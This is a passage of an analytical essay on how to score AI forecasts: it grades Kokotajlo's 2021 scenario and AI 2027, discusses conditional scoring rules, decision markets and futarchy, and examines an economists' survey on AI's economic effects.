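Kokotajlo reviewed his whole scenario with the journalist Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected AI agents that could use a computer in 2025 and useful AI assistants in 2026. Both arrived, although developers trained them on math, coding and web research instead of the games he had imagined. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly with chatbots by 2026, and the number is already in the billions. His worst misses were predicting a flood of AI propaganda, an internet divided along political lines, and new chip factories that would end the chip shortage.

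Kokotajlo's forecast still looks remarkably good at the end of 2026. He got the order of the main technical steps right, from models that predict text to chatbots to agents, and their timing roughly right. If anything, he underestimated how many people would use AI.

It is harder to judge how impressive the predictions were, partly because some of them are vague. One was that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 than in 2023. The 2025 evaluation lists this among the story's most impressive successes, but Collier treats it as a miss because developers did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo also wrote about "bureaucracies" of AI models, which he and Collier now take to mean several AI agents working together. This is a reasonable reading, but in 2021 nobody could have said exactly what would count. Because graders already know what happened, they may read an unclear sentence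 in the way that best fits the outcome.

The 35 predictions also provide much less evidence than 35 independent ones would. Larger models, higher revenue, growing hype and better chatbots were all likely if one bet paid off, namely that existing methods would keep improving with scale. When n predictions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their hit rate is about as informative as the hit rate of

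n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent predictions. If the correlation were 0.3 (an invented figure), 35 predictions would be worth about three.

Kokotajlo's story also attracts attention because it turned out well. OpenAI hired him a year after he published it, and Astral Codex Ten implies that the story was part of the reason. He later wrote the promised sequel, *AI 2027*. Bad AI scenarios from 2021 probably have fewer readers today, and fewer people willing to spend an hour grading them. We don't know how many people tried, so one good scenario is weaker evidence for the method than it would be if Kokotajlo's had been the only attempt.

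### AI 2027 and its moving medians

Kokotajlo's group began work on *AI 2027* in early 2024, when the story's dates were close to his median. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved later. Lifland told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story's takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Lifland's own median for an AI that could do all the coding was 2030. If AI progresses more slowly than in the story, that alone won't show that the writers' probabilities were wrong.

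The writers also didn't just pick the most likely event for each month. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story written that way will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland thinks the group should probably have added more surprises. He knew many details were unlikely, and recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%.

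The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from February 2026, estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. For example, the scenario had AI solving 85% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 81%.

The 65% depends a lot on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The group averaged the predictions within each category first, because it thinks computing power is a weaker sign of the pace of progress than AI's abilities are. That is a sensible reason, but the group chose the weights while grading its own work.

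The group may have graded one of its predictions too harshly. After it published the scenario, a METR study suggested that AI was helping programmers less than people thought, and the group lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, the speedup had only reached the level the scenario assumed for the start of the year. The prediction therefore got a poor grade even though AI had improved a lot, as a member of the AI Futures Project (2026) pointed out.

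Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were roughly accurate. As it predicted, coding agents became much more useful, while general-purpose agents had difficulty attracting users. But the leading company was at most about two months ahead of its competitors, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

As of December 2026, the AI 2027 scenario still looks slightly too fast. In it, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimated a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. If the two figures are comparable, reality is less than a year behind the scenario. Its best-known predictions, full automation of coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year, aren't due yet.

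The writers' forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one, mostly because the group had changed how it modeled AI's contribution to research, and less because of events in the world. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Both moved their medians earlier that spring, and by November Lifland and his coauthors gave roughly even odds that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Someone judging the story by its writers' current views would have thought it years too early in February and close to right in November.

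### Why none of this tests the claim about later AI

Almost all of these forecasts are unconditional predictions of dates and levels. The Good Judgment Project asked some conditional questions, but Mellers and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

The ending of *AI 2027* depends on whether a committee votes to slow down after signs that the AI is misaligned. At most one of the two endings can happen, so nobody will learn whether the other was right. Advanced AI arrives on the same date in both, so they can't be used to compare early arrival with late arrival.

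Even if the story came true in every detail, it would be a single case of early AI with a fast takeoff. Someone who believes that later AI implies faster takeoff could still argue that takeoff would have been even faster if AI had arrived in 2040.

The group's grading exercise links the arrival date to takeoff speed only by assumption. In the story, takeoff starts 1.75 years after publication and lasts one year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* stretches both periods by the same factor. At 84% of the story's pace, takeoff would start after 2.1 years and last 1.2. At 65%, it would start after 2.7 years and last 1.5. Whatever had happened in 2025, this method would have paired a later start with a slower takeoff, because it divides both periods by the same number. The group then adjusted the dates for slower growth in computing power and staff, which gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

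So far, accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 38 resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still disagree about how much those scores matter. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that advanced AI is decades away.

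## How to score a forecast that depends on a condition

AI will arrive either early or late, so part of any forecast that covers both cases can never be checked. Forecasting sites usually deal with this by asking about both possibilities and scoring only the one that occurs. Metaculus (2023) calls such questions "conditional pairs". In an early example, the site's forecasters estimated the chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. They gave 56% if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, won 5% of the search market, and 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short, only the 44% would be scored.

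### When voiding works and when it fails

Voiding doesn't spoil a proper scoring rule as long as forecasters can't affect whether the condition occurs. Suppose a forecaster thinks late AI has probability c and that a fast takeoff has probability p if AI is late, but reports q for the fast takeoff. With void forecasts counting as zero, the expected score is

c × (expected score for reporting q while believing p) + (1 − c) × 0

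Since c only multiplies the expected score, it doesn't change which report is best. For a proper score, the best report is still q = p.

When the probability of the condition, c, is small, forecasters have less incentive to think hard, although reporting their honest probability still gives them the best expected score. If a week of research would improve someone's expected score by 0.1 on an ordinary question, it would improve it by only 0.002 on a question whose condition has a 2% chance of being met.

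Forecasters who can choose which branches to answer can improve their scores by skipping the ones they are unsure about. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.5 if AI is early and 0.95 if it is late. Their expected Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.05 (lower is better), so on a site that ranks people by average score they should leave the early branch blank. The problem is worse with the logarithmic score, because a blank scores zero and any forecast short of certainty scores below zero. A site can require answers to both branches, or it can subtract the score of a 0.5 forecast from each forecast's score and rank people by their totals. With the second method, honest forecasters expect to do at least as well by answering a branch as by leaving it blank.

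The proof also fails when a forecast can influence the condition. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to contribute agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the current forecast, and voids the forecast for the option it doesn't choose.

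If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The expert therefore expects a higher score from lying, which leads the company to the worse investment.

An AI researcher who advises a government on a pause could face the same temptation, and probably a stronger one if they own shares in an AI company. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who care about the decision itself. Chen and colleagues summarize its remedy as compensating such experts for whatever they lose from the decision, which could be expensive for a pause.

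### Scoring the date and the speed together

Forecasters could instead give a joint forecast, with a probability for every combination of arrival date and takeoff speed. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(date, speed) = p(date) × p(speed given date)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log p(date, speed) = log p(date) + log p(speed given date)

Suppose a forecaster gives late AI a probability of 0.6, and a fast takeoff a probability of 0.7 if AI is late. The probability of both is 0.42. If both happen, the score is ln 0.42 = −0.87, the sum of −0.51 for the date and −0.36 for the speed. The forecaster would have scored the same −0.36 on a conditional question with the void rule.

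Scoring the date and the speed separately keeps a bad timeline forecast from hiding a good takeoff forecast. Someone who gave late AI a probability of only 0.1, but gave a fast takeoff 0.7 if AI was late, would score −2.30 for the date and the same −0.36 for the speed.

The Brier score doesn't split this way. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.42 to "late and fast" and 0.18 to "late and slow". One divides the remaining 0.40 evenly between the two early outcomes, and the other puts all of it on "early and fast". If AI is late and takeoff is fast, their squared errors over the four outcomes add up to 0.45 and 0.53. The second forecaster scores worse because of a confident forecast about takeoff if AI is early, which can't be tested when AI is late.

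When there are three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, as Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Hanson also proved that when a market uses this score to pay traders, a conditional bet, such as one on fast takeoff given late AI, leaves the market's probability of the condition unchanged, and that no other score guarantees this.

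Dates and durations are continuous, so p would often be a probability density. Measuring takeoff in months instead of years then shifts everyone's score by the same amount, which doesn't change how forecasters compare.

### Three forecasters and one takeoff

This example uses three new invented forecasters. A believes later AI implies faster takeoff, B believes it implies slower takeoff, and C thinks the date makes no difference. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual takeoff speed, given the actual date.

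| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is early, takeoff is fast | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| AI is early, takeoff is slow | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AI is late, takeoff is fast | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| AI is late, takeoff is slow | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Suppose AI is late and takeoff is fast. A gave this 0.7 and B gave it 0.3, so the evidence favors A over B by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. But A ties with C, who denies any link. A and C would also have tied if takeoff had been slow.

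If AI arrives early, the speed of takeoff can distinguish A's forecast from C's. A slow takeoff would favor A over C by 7 to 3, but A would tie with a fourth forecaster, D, who gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.3 whether AI is early or late. Whichever branch occurs, someone who denies the link between AI timing and takeoff speed could have given the same probability as A. One takeoff can test a forecast of how likely fast takeoff is in the branch that occurs, but it can't test the claimed difference between the branches, because nobody will ever observe both.

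Assumptions about the missing branch can provide a little evidence. Suppose someone gives even odds to A's view and to "no link", and thinks C and D are equally likely to be right if there is no link. "No link" then implies a 0.5 chance of a fast takeoff, compared with A's 0.7 if AI is late. If AI is late and takeoff is fast, the evidence favors A's view by 7 to 5, and its probability rises from 50% to 58%. Someone who took C as the only alternative would stay at 50%. The eight-point increase depends on the first person's prior assumptions, so it probably won't persuade anyone who assumed something else.

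### Using more cases, or scoring a whole model

More cases would help if they existed. Suppose there were many independent takeoffs, half early and half late, and A's numbers were right. On average, it would take about nine early cases to favor A over C by 20 to 1, and the late cases wouldn't help. The hardest forecaster to beat would be one who always says 0.5, since half of all takeoffs would be fast. Favoring A over that forecaster by 20 to 1 would take about 36 cases.

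Individual skills could provide a rough substitute. One could measure how long AI took to go from average human performance to better than any human in skills such as chess, translation and competition math, and check whether it made this transition faster in skills it reached later. But skills that AI learned around the same time depend heavily on the same chips and training methods, so 36 skills would count as far fewer than 36 independent cases. The slowest recent transitions also aren't finished yet (this is called censoring). Even a clear pattern across skills might not hold for AI that improves itself.

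Another approach is to score the whole model that a conditional forecast comes from. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) treats people's conditional forecasts as the parameters of a model that they can't easily put into words. A's numbers might come from a model in which hardware piles up while researchers look for a missing idea. That model also implies predictions about chip production and stalled capabilities, which can be checked much sooner. The logarithmic score works well for this because it splits into one part for each quantity, conditional on the quantities before it, so people can see where a model gained or lost points.

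A model can score well because it predicts chip production accurately, and readers may then mistake that score for evidence about its takeoff claims. Comparing two versions of the model that differ only in whether the date affects takeoff speed would isolate those claims, but the two versions would make the same predictions about everything else, so only the single takeoff could distinguish them. Scoring whole models therefore helps only if the link between date and speed depends on a mechanism that also has visible effects before takeoff.

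### Coherence checks

Coherence checks can be run before any takeoff happens, and they can use both branches of the forecast, including the one that won't occur. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, and two of them fit this claim. One requires P(late and fast) to equal P(late) × P(fast given late). The other is the rule from cross-impact analysis that relates the overall probability of a fast takeoff to its probabilities given early and late AI.

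Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. In a simple version, suppose A is willing to bet at 0.6 on late AI and at 0.7 on a fast takeoff given late AI, but gives "late and fast" only 0.30 instead of the 0.42 those two numbers imply. A trader buys a contract from A for $0.30 that pays $1 if AI is late and takeoff is fast. The trader also sells A two contracts, one for $0.70 that pays $1 if takeoff is fast and is refunded if AI is early, and one for $0.42 that pays $0.70 if AI is late. The trader makes $0.12 whatever happens.

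| What happens | "Late and fast" contract | "Fast given late" contract | "Late" contract | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is early | −$0.30 | $0 | +$0.42 | $0.12 |
| AI is late, takeoff is fast | +$0.70 | −$0.30 | −$0.28 | $0.12 |
| AI is late, takeoff is slow | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | −$0.28 | $0.12 |

The actual measure is based on a market that adjusts its prices by the logarithmic score, so the same gap counts for more when probabilities are near 0 or 1. For instance, someone who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 is off from a total of 1 by 0.1. This is a violation of about 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but their violation is nearly six times as large.

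Paleka and colleagues ran these checks on forecasters built from eight language models, using questions that had resolved by the late summer of 2024. More consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, though other checks revealed little about accuracy. This doesn't mean that making a forecaster more consistent will make it more accurate. When they adjusted a model's answers to fit together, the new forecasts passed more of the checks they had been adjusted for, but did no better on the others and were no more accurate.

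Perhaps consistency and accuracy were correlated mostly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. If so, the checks are useful for spotting careless forecasters but won't do much to settle a dispute between careful ones, since A, B and C can all pass every check. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which should show whether the correlation holds over several years, but testing it on forecasts for the 2040s will take longer.

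A forecaster can fail a consistency check without being careless. In one of Molly's examples, an expert first gives an event a probability of about 10%. The expert then thinks about a related event, estimates the probability of the first event with and without it, and ends up with 13%. The two answers are inconsistent because the expert learned something in between. It makes sense to show forecasters their inconsistencies and let them revise before anyone counts the failures against them.

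### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring, proposed by Karger and colleagues in 2021, scores forecasts without using outcomes. Organizers put forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's typical answer. If people expect the other group to be thoughtful and well informed, their best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer themselves. This method can score both branches, so A and C would no longer tie if AI came late.

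*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues on questions with known answers. People under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than people who only had to introspect. They were slightly less accurate than people under a proper scoring rule, but not significantly so, and they spent as much time and looked at as many sources. A second study used reciprocal scoring on questions with no observable answer, so it could only demonstrate how to apply the method.

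A whole group can be wrong together, as the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were when they underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster who expected the gold medal would have earned a better reciprocal score by hiding that view.

The theory also assumes something that seems wrong for takeoff. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that markets that settle on traders' own answers reward honesty only if the traders have a common prior, meaning they would all agree given the same information. A and C could read the same papers and still disagree, because one thinks AI needs an idea that is still missing and the other doesn't.

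The same tournament asked people to predict what others would forecast. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' forecasts best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who best understand their opponents' arguments worry less. That may be true, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. If most forecasters gave low numbers, those with low numbers would have predicted the others' answers well without understanding anyone's arguments.

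### Conditional markets and decisions

A conditional prediction market applies the void rule by refunding trades if the condition isn't met. A trader might pay $0.70 for a contract that pays $1 if AI is late and takeoff is fast, and get the $0.70 back if AI is early. The price should roughly equal the traders' probability of a fast takeoff given late AI. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, discuss early examples from the 1996 US presidential election.

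In a decision market, somebody uses the prices to choose what to do. Hanson proposed the idea in 1999 and later called its use by governments futarchy. One market would estimate outcomes with a policy, another would estimate outcomes without it, and the government would adopt the policy if the first price was better.

However, these prices don't necessarily show what the policy would cause. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* has a good example that doesn't involve a market. The company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely an AI disaster costing over $1 billion was if the United States passed a law pausing frontier AI training before the end of 2026. Its forecast was 62% with such a law and 8% without one.

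Opus 5 gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing. It reasoned that Congress would pass a pause so quickly only after a terrible shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, would probably cause the damage. The 62% is therefore a sensible forecast for someone waiting to see what Congress does, but it is badly misleading for a senator deciding how to vote.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that conditional markets estimate P(A given B), the probability of A if we observe B, but a decision-maker needs P(A given do(B)), the probability of A if we make B happen. Letting the market choose doesn't automatically fix this. Suppose the market will choose one of two coins to flip, and traders win if it lands heads. One coin lands heads 60% of the time. The other has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails.

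Coin A is slightly better, but a contract on coin B can be worth more because its buyers don't lose money if B turns out to be bad. If traders find out before the flip that B always lands tails, the contract's price collapses, the market chooses A, and everyone who bought B gets a refund. If they find out that B always lands heads, the contract pays $1.

Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market. The organizers were going to reveal the truth about B a day before the market closed. Traders knew that A was more likely to come up heads, but they bid B far above A.

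Hanson agrees that the early prices were misleading, but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price, and someone then uses that information to decide. Prices in Bailey's market were right by the time it closed. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade, so that prices include what the decision-makers know, and announcing just beforehand when the decision will be made.

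In Dynomight's next, harder version, there is a 1 in 30 chance each day that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizers reveal the truth about B. In half of all cases the market closes first, and B then has a 59% chance of heads. In the other half, the contract pays $1 if B is good and gives a refund if it isn't. The contract on B is therefore worth about $0.74 at the start, compared with $0.60 for A. If the market closes that day, B is flipped even though it is the worse coin. Hanson would run a short market before each possible decision with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. That works for coins, since buyers no longer learn the truth about B between buying and the decision.

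*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a decision market can go wrong even with perfect timing. For example, a market might decide whether to build a huge bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but traders may believe that only a thriving country would approve it. They then pay more for contracts that depend on approval, which makes approval more likely. A trader who bets on the statue's real effect loses money to those who follow the common belief.

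The evidence for this is thin, and the essay describes the case as circumstantial. Ford ran markets on how customers would rate possible car features if the company tested them, and traders were too optimistic in the low-priced markets. They may have assumed that Ford would test a feature only if it was promising. But Ford may have canceled some of those markets instead of settling them at zero.

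Hanson's conditions look hard to meet for a pause in AI development. Governments and AI companies will have secret information about AI capabilities, they won't let everyone who has it trade, and they can change their minds at any time. A market on takeoff after a pause would therefore have the sequence Hanson warns about, in which the price comes first, then the information, then the decision.

### Randomizing some of the decisions

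Better wording can help a little. FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It says this works if one specific person is deciding, the forecaster knows the context, and the decision is soon and hard to undo. A grant decision fits these conditions well, but a pause passed by Congress fits them badly, and FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed that example. Even for grants, nobody sees what would have happened under the options not taken, so the causal part of the forecast is hard to score.

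Randomization avoids this problem. If a die roll determines whether a policy is adopted, its adoption can't be a sign of hidden trouble, so P(A given B) equals P(A given do(B)).

Chen and colleagues proved that some randomness is necessary. A decision market can reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen, because experts have no reason to be accurate about something that will never be tried. Their rule divides each score by the probability of the option that was chosen. If the company picks wind only 5% of the time, forecasts about wind count 20 times as much when it does. In the solar and wind example, the honest expert under this rule expects to earn 2/9 of a point (about 0.22) whichever option the company prefers, while the expert who lies about wind expects to lose 0.10.

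According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), the experts don't need to know the exact probability of each option being chosen, as long as they trust that none is zero. But this means someone must sometimes carry out an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that giving such options tiny probabilities leads to wildly varying rewards and large possible losses.

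Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a milder version: randomly reject about 5% of the policies that the market would have approved, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. The random rejections give an unbiased estimate of outcomes without the policy, but the estimate of outcomes with it may still be biased. A commenter pointed out that even the first estimate is unbiased only if the market is conditional on the decision being random. If ordinary decisions count too, 5% randomness removes only about 5% of the misleading correlation.

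*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes voiding the market 99.9% of the time and choosing an option at random in the remaining 0.1%. Traders then care only about the effects of each option, and the decision-maker can use the prices to choose in the other 99.9% of cases. Critics replied that nobody will do careful research for a 1 in 1,000 chance of being paid. The defense is that the organizer can offer a thousand times as much money, which costs about the same on average, or run a thousand markets and settle just one.

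Manipulation may be a bigger problem. Suppose the random choice happens 1% of the time, and otherwise officials pick the contractor with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who inflates its own price gets the contract in 79% of cases and loses its bets in only 0.5%. It could risk over 150 times the value of the contract and still profit on average. Defenders answer that other traders would bet against it if the stakes were scaled up to match. That may be true for a small contract, but a decision worth billions to AI companies would require extraordinary sums.

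An AI company could randomize short delays, although no government will randomize a long pause and nobody can randomize when AI arrives. The company could randomly choose how long to wait before using each new model for research, then compare how fast the research goes afterwards. Many forecasts about those waits could then be scored in the ordinary way. The results would show whether a delay of a few weeks leads to faster progress later, though a ten-year delay, with ten years of new chips, could still work differently.

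## What conditional forecasting studies have asked and found

Researchers who want conditional forecasts about AI have mostly described several futures, asked people what they expect in each, and waited to see which one occurs. A few have instead used forecasts about simulated worlds, which can be run more than once.

### The US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both as they expected it to turn out and under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030.

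In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots do the dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years' worth of research in months or days. An ability counts even if hardly anyone uses it, as long as AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

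The table shows the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecasts. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date shown.

| Scenario for 2030 | Probability | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
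| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

The other groups also thought the rapid scenario was the least likely. Superforecasters gave it 12.6% and the public 18.1%. AI experts expected it to raise growth the most, to 5.3% by 2050.

Economists told to assume that AI would beat people at most things by 2030 still expected growth of only 3.5% two decades later, which is lower than someone who expects a fast takeoff would predict. Many argued that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, or that shortages of energy and chips would hold AI back. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may also have stuck too closely to the historical data the survey displayed next to each question.

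A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but the two groups' growth forecasts for 2030 under that scenario were similar, at 3.0% and 3.3%. The panels had different members, so the higher probability isn't clear evidence that anyone changed their mind. But if conditional forecasts stay stable while opinions about AI's pace change, they will remain useful for longer than ordinary forecasts.

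These forecasts describe associations between AI progress and the economy. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for around 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They calculated this by multiplying the 4.2-percentage-point gap in labor force participation between the slow and rapid scenarios by about 270 million adults. They warn that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from the others in ways besides AI, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

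Their policy questions, by contrast, were causal. For example, they asked participants how a retraining program would change growth, and told them to ignore the conditions under which a government might adopt it. The economists' median estimate was that the program would add 0.1 percentage points to growth.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Karger and colleagues tested each participant's answers for coherence. The three scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the forecasts for the scenarios had to be compatible with the overall forecast. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios can't expect 5% overall. The researchers let participants revise answers that failed and removed some that went uncorrected. This made little difference to the groups' forecasts.

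The economists' published numbers pass a rough version of the same test. Weighting their growth forecasts for 2030 by their scenario probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5

which matches their overall forecast. (Medians across many people don't have to obey this rule exactly.)

Uncertainty was harder to get right. On some questions, participants also gave low and high estimates, but only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a distribution to each set of estimates and worked out what each participant must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios combined, but sometimes no belief was consistent with both distributions.

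Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario a 40% probability, and their growth forecast has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in that scenario but only 1.5 points overall. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the rapid scenario alone contributes 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to the overall variance. But the overall variance is only 2.25, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible.

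Depending on the question, 6 to 16% of the economists' forecasts and 22 to 42% of the public's failed in this way. (These ranges come from the study's table. Its text gives 11 to 21% for economists.) The choice of fitted distribution may have caused some of these failures, but researchers who ask for whole distributions of takeoff length should probably expect many incoherent answers, even from paid experts who have had a chance to fix their mistakes.

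### How the study separates pace from effects

Economists can disagree about growth because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts and split their variance into four parts to find out which source of disagreement matters more.

Two invented forecasters, X and Y, illustrate the method. X gives rapid progress a probability of 40%, and Y gives it 10%. X expects growth of 8% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow or moderate, while Y expects 6% and 2.4%. Both forecasters' growth estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise.

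The pooled probability of rapid progress is 25%. Most of that comes from X, so X's growth forecast gets 80% of the weight in the rapid scenario, making the pooled growth forecast 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for the other scenario. The two forecasts differ by 5.36 percentage points, and the squared difference is 28.7.

| Part of the variance | Calculation for X and Y | Share for X and Y | Share for real economists |
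|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19 | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 28.7 × 0.165 = 4.74 | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 28.7 × 0.0225 = 0.65 | 11% | 0.3% |

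In the second row, 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances of the two people's growth forecasts, one for each scenario. In the third row, 0.165 is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each person's probability of rapid progress. In the last row, 0.0225 is the variance of p between the two people. The final column is for growth in 2030.

X and Y disagree mostly about AI's pace, but among the real economists, disagreement about AI's effects contributed roughly fifty times as much variance as disagreement about its pace. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they expect AI itself to develop differently.

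The last row also shows why disagreement about pace contributed so little variance. That disagreement is multiplied by the squared gap between the scenarios, and the published shares imply that the gap was about one percentage point for the real economists. With a gap of five points, the same disagreement would have contributed 25 times as much variance. The economists disagree about AI's pace (the middle half gave the slow scenario anything from 17 to 60%), but they don't think it matters much for growth by 2030.

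Several features of the method make disagreement about AI progress look like disagreement about its economic effects. One is that the method combines the slow and moderate scenarios. If two economists agree on growth in each scenario, but one expects slow progress and the other moderate, they will give different forecasts for the combination, and the method counts this as disagreement about economic effects. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that correcting this would shift only a few percent of the variance for 2030 from economic effects to AI progress.

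A more serious problem is that the rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one participant may imagine AI that barely qualifies while another imagines superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because participants' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. Karger and colleagues also capped annual growth at 10% in this analysis, so anyone who expects explosive growth after a fast takeoff counts as expecting 10%.

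This problem is worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, but some of that disagreement could instead be about how much AI will improve between 2030 and 2050, when a takeoff might well happen. The conclusion that economists disagree about effects is therefore fairly convincing for 2030 but much less so for 2050.

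### Could anyone tell which scenario occurred?

Participants forecast which of the three scenarios a panel of experts would say AI matched best overall. This method ensures that one scenario is always chosen. If AI had to match every detail of a scenario, all three conditions would probably fail and every conditional forecast would be void.

A panel could vote on the scenarios in 2030, but the result might depend on its rules. The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Suppose AI reaches the rapid level in the first three and only the slow level in the other two. A panel that chose the level reached in most areas would pick "rapid", while one that averaged the areas would pick "moderate". Such uneven progress is quite likely. Participants whose written explanations departed from the scenarios most often expected AI to advance faster at cognitive work and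 slower in robotics.

When the panel votes also matters. If its members already know that the economy boomed, they may be more inclined to call AI progress rapid. The condition would then depend partly on the outcome it is supposed to predict, and rapid progress would appear correlated with high growth even if the two were unrelated. The panel could avoid this by voting before the growth figures come out.

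People can therefore resolve the "best match" condition only by judgment, and two careful panels could reach different answers. That may be good enough for comparing broad economic forecasts, but it would be a poor way to decide whether AI arrived in 2034 or 2036, because no scenario description is that precise.

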